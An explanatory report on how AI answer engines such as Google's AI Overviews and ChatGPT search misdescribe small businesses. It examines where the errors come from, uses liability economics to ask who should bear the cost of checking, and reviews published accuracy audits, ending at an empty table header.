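# Who Pays for Checking AI Answers About Businesses

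## What answer engines change for firms and their customers

An answer engine replies to a query with text it composes, usually from web pages it retrieves, instead of only a list of links. Google's version is the AI Overview, an AI-written summary that usually appears above the ordinary links on the results page. Google made it part of default search in the United States in May 2024 and had extended it to more than 100 countries by early 2025, according to *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026). OpenAI added web search to its chatbot, ChatGPT, on 31 October 2024.

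People ask these services about businesses. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search*, a user asks where to eat on a Friday night in Positano, Italy, and gets a list of local restaurants. When such an answer is wrong, someone has to notice, get it changed and deal with the customer who relied on it. A large chain can give that work to a department, but the owner has to do it at a small producer, meaning a business with few staff and nobody employed for legal, search or reputation work.

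### One query, two routes

Take a bakery with a one-page website. The top of the page reads "Open Sundays, 8 to 1", and the next line adds "April to September". Further down, the page lists a sourdough loaf at $7. On a Saturday night in November, a customer wants to know whether the bakery opens on Sunday and what it charges.

A search engine that returns a list of links looks up the query in its index (its stored record of web pages), ranks what it finds, and displays titles with a line or two of text. Its role ends when the customer clicks a link, quite likely the bakery's own. The customer then reads on that page that Sunday opening ended in September.

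An answer engine starts much as a search engine does, then writes a response from the pages it finds. According to Google's guide for website owners, a model first generates several related queries and runs them together, which Google calls query fan-out. In the guide's example, a question about a weedy lawn leads to searches on herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. The bakery question might lead to separate searches for hours and prices. Google's ordinary ranking systems then retrieve pages from the index, its AI systems review particular information in those pages, and a model writes a response with links to supporting pages. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)* includes Google's explanation that AI Overviews use the old system for retrieval and ranking, with a separate AI component for the summary. OpenAI's *Searching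 the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT also rewrites the user's question when it uses an outside search provider, typically into one or more targeted queries.

The bakery's page is only one possible source for an answer. Google's guide also mentions the Business Profile, a listing that a firm can manage on Google, and what people write about products and services in blogs, videos and forums. A three-year-old review by a local food blogger may appear in the same answer as the bakery's own price list.

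A customer might see the answer "Yes, the bakery is open on Sundays from 8 to 1. A sourdough loaf costs $7," with links beside it. Most sessions seem to end without a visit to an outside website. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, followed US desktop users from October 2024 to July 2025 and found such a visit in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. People use the two services for different tasks, and ChatGPT answers some questions without searching the web, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the answer format alone.

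### Where the errors enter

An answer engine's data can be out of date before a customer asks a question. An index holds a page as it stood at the last crawl, and Google's *AI features and your website* says a new crawl can take from several days to several months, though an owner can request one. If the bakery raises its price to $8 on Monday, the index may still show the old price weeks later, and the blogger may never update their page. If a chatbot answers from its training alone, its facts are as old as the training data.

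Entity conflation, the attachment of true facts about one firm to another, starts at retrieval. Suppose two bakeries in neighbouring towns share a name. If the answer engine drops the town when it rewrites a customer's query, it retrieves pages about both bakeries, and the model then merges them into one sentence. Someone reading the pages separately would have seen two different addresses, but the merged sentence may not include either.

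The sample answer about Sunday opening has a different fault. It leaves out "April to September", which was lost when the system selected a passage or the model shortened it. The customer will find the bakery closed, even though every word of the answer appears on the bakery's own site and the link leads there. A check that only looks for matching words in the source would pass this answer.

Composing the answer can also introduce a claim that no source contains. A language model generates text by predicting what is likely to come next, so it can give a plausible price for a croissant even if no retrieved page lists one. The link beside that price may lead to a page that doesn't mention croissants. OpenAI warns users that search results and citations can be "incomplete, outdated, or incorrect".

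These assignments follow from how the steps work, but in practice one wrong answer can have several causes. The assignments matter because each kind of error needs a different fix. A firm can fix staleness on its own site by updating the page and waiting. It can guard against a lost condition by writing the months into the same sentence as the hours. Conflation is harder to fix, since the bakery's page was already correct and editing it may change nothing. With an invented price, there is no faulty page to correct.

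### What the click used to do

Before answer engines, search engines often sent customers to a page that the firm itself maintained, because the information was there. This was also an unintended safeguard, since customers who had been misled by an old review would read the firm's own words before buying. The baker could post "closed tomorrow" at ten at night, and everyone who visited the page after that would read it. That single edit took the same effort whether it reached ten readers or ten thousand.

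Before AI Overviews, many small firms had no website or neglected the one they had. Google's results page had also long shown hours and phone numbers from business listings, so customers could get them without clicking through to a firm's site. But a listing was a short set of fields that the owner could look up and edit. The wording of an AI-composed answer can change with the question, and the owner has no text to log in and change.

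Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan say search engines are shifting from routing demand to fulfilling it. They are concerned about publishers, who lose advertising and subscriptions when they lose visits. A bakery earns nothing from page views, so it loses nothing when a customer gets the right hours without clicking. The risk to the bakery is a wrong answer, which customers used to have a fair chance of catching on its own page before they set out.

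### The verification burden

A firm's verification burden is the total cost of making sure that what customers learn about it is true. Monitoring cost is the part spent on repeatedly checking what answer engines display about the firm. The checks have to be repeated because the answers change. Google tells site owners that AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational form of search, may use different models and so give different responses, and that AI Overviews often do not appear at all. An owner who types in the bakery's name once and sees nothing wrong has checked only one wording on one evening. Putting ten likely questions to three engines every week, at two minutes each, takes an hour a week, and most of those hours will turn up nothing. Google offers site owners a report on how their content performs in its AI features, but the report measures a site's visibility and would not show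 the baker that an answer had taken a price from somebody else's blog.

Correction cost covers the work of getting a known false answer changed, which includes tracing the claim to its source, writing to the blogger, reporting the answer to the engine, waiting, and checking whether it worked. Customer-handling cost covers the time, refunds and lost sales that follow when customers act on something false. A firm can see some of this cost, as when a customer at the counter insists on the $5 loaf from the old review. But it has no record of the customer who read that the shop was closed and went elsewhere, so its own estimate of this cost will tend to be too low.

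Four parties could take on the work of checking AI answers about businesses. The engine could check a fact before displaying it, and Google does something close to this in one setting. Since July 2025, according to PPC Land's *Google Search gets agents, a new search box and Gemini 3.5* (2026), AI Mode has been able to contact US businesses on a user's behalf to check availability and prices. The information is current and the engine pays for the call, but the business loses staff time when someone stops serving customers to answer the phone.

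The customer could check the answer instead, as OpenAI recommends: "Open a cited source to check that it supports the answer". This is sensible advice and takes little effort for one question, but it uses up much of the time the answer saved, and a customer with no reason to doubt the answer has no reason to check it. The owner of the source site, here the blogger, could update an old review but may not know that anyone still relies on it. That leaves the firm, which knows the correct information and loses the sale if the answer is wrong, but did not write the answer and does not see it when the customer does. If none of the four checks the answer, an error often means a wasted trip for the customer and a lost sale for the firm.

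### How large the channel is

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said at the company's developer conference in May 2026 that AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had over 1 billion (Pichai, *I/O 2026*, 2026). By July Google had combined the two into a single search experience. Conventional search has not shrunk. In October Pichai told investors that AI was driving the growth in search queries, which had reached its fastest yearly rate in five years (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026).

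ChatGPT is smaller than Google but growing quickly. Adam Fry of OpenAI says its search-like queries now amount to roughly one-fifth of Google's (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). Fry counts a search whenever a question sends ChatGPT to the web, and says users now look up people, places and things, among other subjects. Shi and colleagues point out that the source of the Google figure is unclear, so the ratio is rough. For the EU, OpenAI is legally required to report user numbers. Its *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives an average of 185.6 million monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU for the six months to the end of September 2026, up about 54% from 120.4 million a year earlier (Euronews, 2025). EU law treats a search engine as very large from 45 million users, and ChatGPT received that status on 31 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission designates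 ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

None of these figures counts questions about businesses separately, and a monthly user of AI Overviews may see only a few overviews. Still, if one in a hundred of those users asked about one local firm each month, that would be 25 million questions a month.

### Whether any of this is new

Firms have arguably always lived with wrong information about themselves. A wrong phone number in a printed directory stayed wrong until the next edition, review sites have always carried outdated menus, and no one can correct every neighbour who says the bakery has closed down. An answer composed from current web pages may well be right more often than these sources, and when it is right it spares the baker a phone call about Sunday hours. It can also bring in people who would never have found the shop, as with the visitor to Positano, who did not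 need to know the name of a single restaurant.

Google supports a version of this argument with its own figures. In July, Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that AI features in search were sending billions of clicks to websites every week. In its advice to site owners, the company adds that people have been visiting a greater diversity of sites, and that those who click from a page with an AI Overview tend to stay longer. But billions of clicks could be more or fewer than the same queries would have produced without the AI features, and Google does not give that comparison. Longer visits may mean only that people with a quick question no longer click. For a bakery, the number of clicks is also a poor guide to how many customers arrived knowing the right hours.

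So wrong answers do not by themselves show that small producers are worse off. The work of checking may have grown, because errors now reach more customers or take more work to correct. It may have shifted to firms from customers, who used to check without noticing when they opened the firm's page. Or it may be about the same as before but easier to see, since anyone can photograph a false answer on a screen, which they couldn't do with a neighbour's spoken mistake.

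## Economic theory on who should check and who has a reason to

Economists who study accidents prefer the legal rule that minimizes the combined cost of precautions and the accidents that still happen. They call the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply the least-cost avoider, and they usually advise making that party pay for the harm so that it has a reason to prevent it. A false answer about a bakery is a small accident of this kind. The engine can often check its answers more cheaply than the bakery can, but the bakery bears the loss, so the engine may have little reason to check.

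### Where the argument comes from

The theory starts with the economist Ronald Coase's "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960), which discusses a confectioner whose noisy machinery disturbed a doctor at work. Coase argued that the problem is reciprocal. The noise harms the doctor, but silencing the machines would harm the confectioner, so the question is which harm is more serious, not simply how to restrain the confectioner. By the same reasoning, an engine is not necessarily the right party to check an answer just because it wrote the answer. Checking costs money, and an engine that had to check everything might answer fewer questions.

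If bargaining cost nothing, the parties would reach the cheapest arrangement whatever the law said. A bakery that stood to lose $1,000 from a wrong answer would pay the engine's operator a few dollars to get it right. The law would still decide which of them bore the cost. But bargaining takes time, and a baker who doesn't know that an answer is wrong won't bargain to correct it. *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost* explains that the later part of Coase's article deals with a world full of such transaction costs. In that world, a bad rule can keep doing harm because the people it hurts cannot easily bargain around it.

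The legal scholar Guido Calabresi turned this into advice for courts. If one party can avoid a harm at lower cost than the other, a rule that makes that party liable is efficient. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) traces the idea of the least-cost avoider to Calabresi's 1970 book on accident costs and his 1972 article with Jon Hirschoff, which used the phrase "cheapest cost avoider".

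The economist Steven Shavell gives a mathematical version in *Liability for accidents* (2008). It starts with one-sided care, where only the injurer can reduce the risk. The injurer spends *x* on care, and an accident then happens with probability *p(x)* and does harm *h*. The social goal is to minimize *x + p(x)h*. Under strict liability the injurer pays *h* after every accident, so this sum is also the injurer's own expected cost, and the injurer chooses the right amount of care. Under a negligence rule the injurer pays only if its care fell below a standard. If the court sets the standard at the right level, the injurer meets it, because that costs less than taking less care and paying for the harm. The two rules produce the same care, but under negligence the victims bear the harm from accidents that still happen.

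With two-sided care, the victim can also reduce the risk by spending *y*, and the sum becomes *x + y + p(x,y)h*. Under plain strict liability, victims who know they will get full compensation have no reason to be careful. The usual remedy is a defence of contributory negligence, under which a careless victim recovers nothing. Each side then takes the care it should, provided the court can work out how much care the victim should take.

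### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Over a year, an engine answers questions about 10,000 small firms and misdescribes one in ten. Each misdescribed firm loses $1,000, so the total loss is $1,000,000.

The engine could check what it tells customers about each firm, at $2 per firm, and remove 80% of the errors. Checking all 10,000 firms would cost $20,000 and leave 200 errors, which do $200,000 of harm, for a total of $220,000. A firm could instead monitor the engine's answers itself for $300 a year and catch 60% of the errors in time.

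| Who checks | Cost of checking | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| The engine | $20,000 | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| Every firm | $3,000,000 | $400,000 | $3,400,000 |

Monitoring by every firm would cost more than the errors do, and no owner would choose it anyway. Before knowing whether the engine has its details wrong, a firm faces a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000, an expected loss of $100. Monitoring costs $300 and removes 60% of that expected loss, saving $60 on average. An owner who never checks what ChatGPT tells people about the shop may therefore be making a sensible decision.

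Customers could also check, by opening the firm's page before they set out. If customers ask 200 questions a year about each firm and each check takes 20 seconds, they would spend about 11,000 hours on 2 million checks. At $15 an hour, that time is worth roughly $167,000, eight times the engine's bill, because each customer repeats work that the engine could do once.

So the engine's operator is the least-cost avoider by a wide margin. Its check would be worth making at any price below $80 per firm, forty times the assumed cost. But the operator compares the cost of checking with its own losses, not the firms'. Preventing 800 errors would cost it $20,000, or $25 each, so it checks only if it loses at least $25 per error. If errors cost it nothing, it saves the $20,000 by not checking, and the firms lose an extra $800,000.

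A customer who wrongly hears that one bakery has closed may buy bread from another, which then gains some of what the first one lost. The first bakery still loses the full $1,000, but economists count only the net loss as a cost to society. If rivals pick up $700 of each $1,000, the net loss is $300 per error, and the engine's check prevents $240,000 of net harm for $20,000. The check remains worthwhile until the net loss falls below $25 per error.

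The engine could also sell the $2 check to firms. The check reduces a firm's expected loss by $80, so any price between $2 and $80 would leave both sides better off. By Coase's reasoning, this would be as efficient as making the engine pay. Small firms would then be paying the engine to correct its own mistakes, and an engine that sold corrections would earn less if its free answers became more accurate.

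### Facts that only the firm knows

The result reverses for the daily special. Suppose the bakery changes its special on each of its 300 trading days and the other figures stay the same. To stay up to date, the engine would have to check every day, at a cost of $600 a year per firm, to prevent $80 of harm. The baker has already written the special on a board, and typing the same line into the website might take 20 seconds, worth about 10 cents, or $30 a year. If that prevents the same $80 of harm, it is worth doing, and the baker is the least-cost avoider.

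Most facts about a business change more often than its opening hours, which change a few times a year, but less often than the special. At $2 a check, the engine breaks even at 40 checks a year. A firm also needs to publish a fact only once for all engines to use it, whereas three engines that each telephone the shop take up staff time three times. This favours having the firm publish the fact and the engine copy it correctly.

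That is Shavell's two-sided care, and it shows the problem with a rule that always made the engine pay, since a bakery sure of compensation could leave last year's prices on its website. With a defence of contributory negligence, the engine would not have to pay for prices the bakery had failed to update. It would still have to pay for dropping "April to September" from the Sunday hours, because the bakery had published the condition and could have done little more. The $2 check in the example also depends on the firm's care, because the engine needs a reliable source to check against. For a bakery with no website and an unclaimed listing, the engine might have to telephone.

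### Why the engine's own reason to check may be weak

A search or answer service is usually a two-sided platform, a business that serves two groups who need each other and may charge them differently. Searchers typically pay nothing, and advertisers pay to reach them. The platform has a commercial reason to look after both groups because it loses money if either leaves. A bakery that has never bought an advertisement is in neither group, though the platform's answers affect its sales every day. If a wrong answer reduces those sales, the bakery's loss is an externality, a cost that one party's decision imposes on another who has no say in it and isn't compensated.

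Spier and Van Loo call people in this position "involuntary bystanders" and argue that the case for platform liability is strongest when bystanders are the victims. They compare the platform to a factory that pollutes its neighbourhood and has little financial reason to buy filters. On this view, platforms may well protect their users, because users can leave, but bystanders can't threaten to leave a platform they never joined.

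The bakery is in much the same position. It can ask an engine not to use its website, but the engine can still describe it from the food blogger's review. If it withdrew its page from Google's index, it would also lose its ordinary search visitors. Either way, losing one bakery's page would make no noticeable difference to an engine.

Customers might protect the firm by leaving an engine that misleads them, but only if they notice the error. Someone who reads that the bakery is open and finds it shut knows that the answer was wrong, although they may blame the baker. But if the answer wrongly lists the bakery as shut, the customer goes elsewhere and never finds out. The bakery then loses a sale, while the engine loses nothing because the customer leaves satisfied.

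Lawsuits could in principle make the engine bear the loss, and in the worked example few would have to succeed. If one error in 40 led to a payment of the full $1,000, the engine would pay an average of $25 per error and would start checking. But Shavell explains that even this may not happen, because a victim sues only if the expected award exceeds the cost of the suit. In his example, a precaution costs a hundredth of the harm and would prevent it entirely, but if the harm is smaller than the cost of suing, nobody sues and the injurer never takes the precaution. A bakery's $1,000 loss fits this example quite well.

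Shavell proposes raising damages when injurers often escape liability. If the chance of having to pay for harm *h* is *q*, damages of *h/q* restore the right incentive, so an injurer who pays one time in ten should pay ten times the harm. He also notes that liability works best where victims naturally see the harm. Regulation may do better where someone has to look for it, as with the baker, who cannot see the customers who stayed away.

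An engine may even profit from a less helpful service. Hagiu and Jullien (2007), in *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?*, model an intermediary that knows which of two stores each consumer prefers and chooses how often to send people to that store first. Visits take consumers' time, and the intermediary earns money on each one. Sending some people to the wrong store first produces extra visits, because many of them go on to the right one. But it also drives away the people who most dislike searching.

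In an invented example, a service earns 10 cents for each store visit. If it sends 1,000 people straight to the store they want, it makes $100. If it sends a fifth of them to another store first and 50 people give up on the service, the remaining 950 make 1,140 visits and it earns $114. If 200 people give up, the other 800 make 960 visits and it earns $96. Diversion raises revenue as long as few enough people leave. In Hagiu and Jullien's model, diversion can be profitable even when perfect guidance would cost the intermediary nothing. Their examples include shopping malls laid out to lengthen the walk between the big stores, and Google's sponsored results, which users reach more easily than the eleventh ordinary result even when that result is more relevant.

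Hagiu and Jullien's model of search diversion assumes that stores have joined the intermediary, that consumers know how reliable it is, and that it diverts people on purpose. False answers about bakeries don't fit this definition, since an engine may get Sunday hours wrong by accident. The model still helps explain the quality of a service, because in it an intermediary improves its guidance only as far as doing so raises its own revenue, which comes from whoever pays for visits. *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2013) adds that platforms which charge consumers for access have less reason to divert them. An engine funded by subscriptions should therefore gain less from diversion than one funded by advertising, though how much any engine gains is a question for experiments on paid clicks.

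### What size does to the sums

Checking costs are largely fixed. Spending an hour a week asking three engines questions costs about $1,200 a year at $23 an hour, and a bakery needs much the same hour whether it sells 50 loaves a day or 500. That $1,200 is 0.6% of sales for a firm that sells $200,000 a year and 0.006% for one that sells $20 million. If both keep 5% of sales as profit, checking takes 12% of the small firm's profit and 0.12% of the large firm's.

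The benefit of checking, however, grows with the firm's size. At the error and success rates in the worked example, monitoring at $1,200 a year pays only if an error would cost the firm more than $20,000. That is a tenth of the small firm's annual sales and a thousandth of the large firm's. So the large firm could reasonably monitor every week and the small firm not at all, even though both face the same engine and error rate.

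The comparison somewhat overstates large firms' advantage. A chain with $20 million in sales may have more answers to check, because it may have 40 branches, each with its own hours. But it can spread the cost of software and one trained employee across all of them, and if it spends heavily on advertising, its complaints are more likely to get a reply. A $2 check costs the engine the same whether the firm is large or small, so moving the work to the engine would remove most of the small firm's disadvantage.

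### What the formal models prove

In *Holding Platforms Liable*, Hua and Spier (2025) ask when a platform should pay for harm that others do through it. In their model, a platform connects users, who join free, with firms, which pay a price for each interaction. Some firms are safe and some are harmful. The harmful firms gain more from each interaction but hurt users more often, and the harm exceeds the gain. The platform can deter them by charging a high price, or it can pay for audits that find and block some of them.

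If harmful firms have to pay in full for the harm they cause, they stay off the platform, and making the platform liable adds nothing. The problem is firms that are "judgment proof", meaning they cannot pay or nobody can make them pay. Hua and Spier prove that when the firms' own liability is low enough, a platform with no liability does no auditing and admits the harmful firms, collecting a fee from each while someone else bears the harm.

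They also prove that full liability can make the platform audit too much. Consider an invented example that satisfies the model's assumptions. A harmful firm gains $40 from an interaction and has a 50% chance of doing $100 of harm, so society loses $10 on average. Safe firms, the large majority, gain $20 and have a 10% chance of doing the same harm. If none of the firms can pay damages, the platform charges $20, the most that safe firms will pay. Without liability, it earns $20 from each harmful interaction. If it must pay the full $100 whenever harm occurs, it loses $30 on average, three times what society loses, so it audits too much. If it must pay $60 instead, it loses $10 on average, the same as society.

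In general, if the harm is *d*, the firm's liability is *s*, and the probability of harm is *b* for harmful firms and *g* for safe ones, the best platform liability is *d − s − (1 − g/b)(t − s)*. Here *t* is the firm liability at which both kinds of firm would profit equally from joining, $50 in the example, and the formula applies when *s* is no higher than *t*. The last term is subtracted because the platform ignores the profit a firm loses when the platform blocks it.

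The case for liability weakens when users can refuse to deal with a firm, as on a shopping site. Users who expect harm pay less, so sellers can afford only smaller fees and the platform loses by having harmful sellers. If users can see how much auditing the platform does and take all the harm into account, liability is unnecessary and can make matters worse. If they take all the harm into account but can't see the auditing, some liability still helps.

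Hua and Spier's model fits AI answers badly in one central respect, because it assumes that firms harm users and the platform fails to stop them. When an AI engine invents a bakery's closing time, the engine itself harms the firm. Hua and Spier say their basic analysis would be the same if the victims were bystanders, so the bakery can take the place of the injured user. But their model has no equivalent of an engine that writes the harmful sentence itself. There is no harmful firm to block or drive away with higher fees, except perhaps the blogger whose old review misled the engine. The engine's operator can also afford to pay damages, so the main reason for making a platform liable for someone else's harm doesn't apply. Shavell's simpler model, with one injurer and one victim, is a closer match.

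One variable that does carry over is the share of the harm that users consider when they decide. A customer choosing where to buy bread barely considers how a false answer harms the baker. When that share is zero, the shopping-site model gives the same result as the basic one, and user choice gives the platform no reason to check.

Spier and Van Loo apply these results to how courts should decide liability. Like Hua and Spier, they focus on harm by third parties rather than a platform's own bad acts, but they suggest a test that suits answer engines. Courts should ask what a platform can prevent at reasonable cost, and they can expect more of one whose algorithms decide what users see. An engine that selects the sources and composes the answer is more involved than a site that only hosts a review. They also warn courts against asking what precautions a platform has taken in the past, since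 platforms could then escape liability by taking none.

Two recent models deal with checking directly. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. Automation gets cheaper as computing power grows. Verification takes human time. It costs more when wages are higher or errors take longer to appear, and less when the checker has more experience. A firm automates a task if a machine does it for less than the human wage, but verifies the result only if that costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay for safety. Otherwise, the automated result goes out unchecked.

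Their first proposition states that as computing power grows without limit, the share of tasks worth automating approaches 100%, while human experience still limits the share worth verifying. The proof is short because most of the result is already in the assumption that computing power lowers the cost of automating but not of verifying. Catalini and colleagues' explanation of why firms release unchecked work is more useful here. They argue that doing so becomes privately rational because the firm keeps the gain and others share the risk. They recommend liability rules, which in their model raise the verification budget. In the worked example, an engine that pays nothing for its errors has a verification budget of zero, so even a $2 check is too expensive.

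The human side of Catalini and colleagues' model fits less well. They have in mind scarce experts who supervise AI agents on long and difficult tasks, but a baker needs no expertise, and doesn't have to look anything up, to know whether the bakery opens on Sunday. The cost comes from having thousands of such facts spread among thousands of people, and once firms have published them, software can do much of the work of comparing AI answers with them. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks. A second model could well read "Open Sundays, 8 to 1", ignore the next line as the first did, and approve the answer.

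Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, study whether competition makes AI services verify what they sell. In the paper, services buy answers from large models, may spend effort checking them, and resell them to users who pay in every period. Users cannot see this effort. A false answer ends the relationship, and the service loses all future income from that user. Services make no effort if future business has no value to them, but they do check if it has enough value, and they check more when a larger share of their users has a lot to lose from an error. In the paper's numerical example, services also switch to a more expensive model, with an error rate of 13% instead of 20%, once users with a lot to lose make up about a quarter of the market.

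For the bakery, the important part of the model is that users leave the service after a false answer. Suppose a check reduces the chance of an error from 20% to 5% and a user's future business is worth $2. Ignoring discounting, the check saves the service 15% of $2, so the service will spend up to 30 cents on it. Iyidogan and Ozkes assume that the user always notices a false answer. If users notice only one error in ten, the saving falls to 3 cents, and it is zero for an error they never notice, such as one that quietly sends them to another shop. The model gives good reason to expect careful answers for a lawyer who pays for them and will lose a case if they are wrong, but much less reason to expect careful answers about a third party.

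### Replies to the case for making engines pay

Competition may improve accuracy more than these models imply. Many errors about firms also hurt customers, and a customer who drives to a closed bakery has good reason to try another engine next time. In the worked example, the engine would check without any law if it lost an average of $25 per error, which would happen if one error in ten drove away a user worth $250. In an extension with two rival platforms, Hua and Spier find that fierce competition can lead to too much auditing, and that the best level of liability can be lower than for a monopolist. Whether engines lose users at close to that rate is an empirical question. The argument is strongest for errors that customers discover and for firms that customers ask about often.

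A more worrying possibility for small producers is that liability leads engines to stop mentioning them. Suppose that an engine earns $5 a year from questions about one bakery, and that being mentioned brings the bakery $50 of profit. Even after a $2 check, a 2% chance of an error remains, with an expected cost of $20. An engine that had to pay for every error would spend $22 to earn $5, so it would do better to leave the bakery out. The bakery would then lose $50 of profit, which is more than the $20 of expected harm avoided. Larger firms would stay in the answers because they attract more questions.

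To address this problem, Spier and Van Loo propose damages equal to the net harm, which is the harm to others minus the benefit to users. In their example, some content harms others by 40, benefits users by 15 and earns the platform 30. Society gains from keeping it, since the total benefit of 45 exceeds the harm. A platform liable for the full 40 would remove the content because it earns only 30 from it, but would keep it if liable for the net harm of 25. They cite copyright as an area where the law does give platforms a reason to act. YouTube handled more than 1.5 billion copyright actions in 2022, over 99% automatically, and many commentators complain that platforms also remove material that doesn't infringe copyright.

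A negligence rule handles the bakery's case more simply than a calculation of net harm does. If the engine owes nothing once it has made the $2 check, it makes the check, earns its $5 and keeps mentioning the bakery. But firms bear the harm from the 200 errors that remain, and a court has to decide what counts as an adequate check on a technology that changes every few months. Shavell adds that negligence does not limit how much of an activity the injurer engages in. An engine that met the standard could answer more questions about more firms, and the firms would bear the harm from the extra errors.

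The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a research centre, accepts the least-cost-avoider test but is wary of its implications. Its paper *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, which concerns material that users post on platforms, proposes that platforms should take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm, and that the cost of liability should fall on whoever can best prevent it. It follows that the platform should not pay where a user or a firm could prevent the harm more cheaply. This is sometimes the case with AI answers, as the examples of today's special and a baker who leaves an old price list online show.

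For defamation and similar wrongs in what users post, ICLE would make the platform liable only if it failed to remove something that it knew, or should have known, was defamatory. ICLE's reasons are the volume of material, the loose connection between a platform and the people who post there, and the risk of chilling free expression. The second reason is hard to apply to an answer that the engine composed itself, a distinction that courts have begun to consider. Volume and the risk of losing useful answers are concerns for engines too. But if "should have known" came to mean little more than "had received a complaint", somebody would have to find the error and complain. In the worked example, this would fall to the firm, which doesn't check because checking would cost it $300 and save it $60.

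## Accuracy audits and the cost of monitoring

The worked example assumed that an engine describes one firm in ten incorrectly. Published audits report error rates from 2% of claims to nearly two-thirds of firms, largely because the auditors asked different questions and counted different things as errors. The best-known figure, that Google's AI Overviews are correct about nine times in ten, comes from a test of general knowledge.

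### Google's nine in ten

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to measure the accuracy of AI Overviews. Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, using questions from SimpleQA, a set that OpenAI built to test language models. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times report, puts accuracy at 85% in October, when Google's Gemini 2 model answered the most complex questions, and 91% in February, after the move to Gemini 3. When asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, the overview answered 1987, but a Jamaican newspaper had reported the opening in May 1986.

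*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), Oumi's own account, describes a narrower sample. Oumi kept only overviews whose links all led to specific passages that its software could find, which left 1,609 for Gemini 3. It used GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to compare each answer with the one in SimpleQA, and its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the linked passages supported every claim. About 91% of the overviews had the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported.

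The evidence that Gemini 3 improved accuracy is weaker than the headline suggests. Oumi could compare the two models directly on only 158 questions. Accuracy on those questions rose from 89% to 94%, a gain of about eight questions, while the share of answers that were right but included an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%.

Google objected that Oumi had used one AI to grade another, on an old benchmark full of errors, with questions that people don't search for. The objection to AI grading counts more against the support figures than the accuracy figures, since a model can easily tell 1987 from 1986. Oumi checked its graders by hand, but on small samples, one of which had just 25 overviews. On the benchmark's errors, Webb replies that Gemini models score within about 3% of each other on SimpleQA and on a corrected version that Google prefers.

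The third objection is the hardest to dismiss. Ortiz writes in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that each SimpleQA question needed a single indisputable answer that would not change over time, and that an earlier OpenAI model had to have got it wrong. The set is therefore harder than everyday searching in that its questions had already produced errors, but easier in that it excludes every fact that changes, such as a bakery's prices, its hours and whether it is still in business.

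*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) tested 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got an overview for 13.7% of them. The Times report's estimate of "tens of millions" of wrong answers an hour assumes an overview on every search. At 13.7%, the same calculation gives about 7 million. The study split the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and used an AI checker to compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages. The cited pages did not support 11% of the claims and contradicted 2.7%. Two people relabelled 100 of the claims and agreed with the checker on 98.

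Oumi found a third of claims unsupported, three times the rate Xu and colleagues found. The gap is probably due in part to Oumi giving its checker only the linked passages, while Xu and colleagues used whole pages. Xu and colleagues left out social media pages, though, and estimate that their unsupported share could be as low as 5% if those pages backed the claims that cited them. This test checks whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, so an answer repeating the blogger's old price would pass.

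Human experts have graded answers too, on a much smaller scale. In November 2025 the British consumer group Which? gave ChatGPT 64%, AI Overviews 70% and Perplexity, another answer engine, 71%. The Independent reports that the test had 40 questions on subjects such as money, law and health, and that the ratings included usefulness and ethical responsibility. The scores therefore don't measure accuracy alone.

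### Audits of answers about local businesses

Academic studies of AI recommendations for local businesses have mostly checked whether the businesses exist. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, asked for doctors, nursing homes, hospitals and financial advisers in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas, then looked up each name and city in an official register. When an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-terra, answered without searching the web, 11% of the doctors and 33% of the nursing homes it recommended matched an entry. With search, 64% and 71% did.

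An unmatched name could belong to a real doctor in a suburb, because Ibrahim and Zaki looked only in each area's principal city. But 46% of the unmatched doctors that the model named without search shared a name with a real clinician somewhere else, and a patient would have had trouble spotting that.

*Invisible to the Machine* (Pitenin, 2026) compared AI recommendations with a list of all 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars that Google showed in two parts of Bali. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, all searching the web, gave 2,208 answers with 12,439 mentions of venues. Only one name, mentioned ten times, looked invented, but 93 mentions (under 1%) were of places that had closed permanently. Pitenin could not trace another 12% of mentions to any venue. Norly, a company with a commercial interest in the subject, paid for the study.

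Neither audit checked opening hours or prices. The only published error rates for these details, and for phone numbers and services, appear to come from companies that sell monitoring or marketing. PPC Land reports an audit by Empirank, a research firm whose business is getting companies into AI answers. Searchable, which sells AI visibility software, ran two British tests. *London SMEs suffer AI misinformation in search tests* (Lagonsin, 2026) covers the test on London businesses, and Retail Focus covers the one on high street retailers. *Does ChatGPT hallucinate local businesses?* gives results from Insites, which sells audits to marketing agencies. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, tested answers about itself in *AI Declined to Answer Prompts About Our Brand 31% of the Time*.

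| Tester | Engines and date | Standard of truth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
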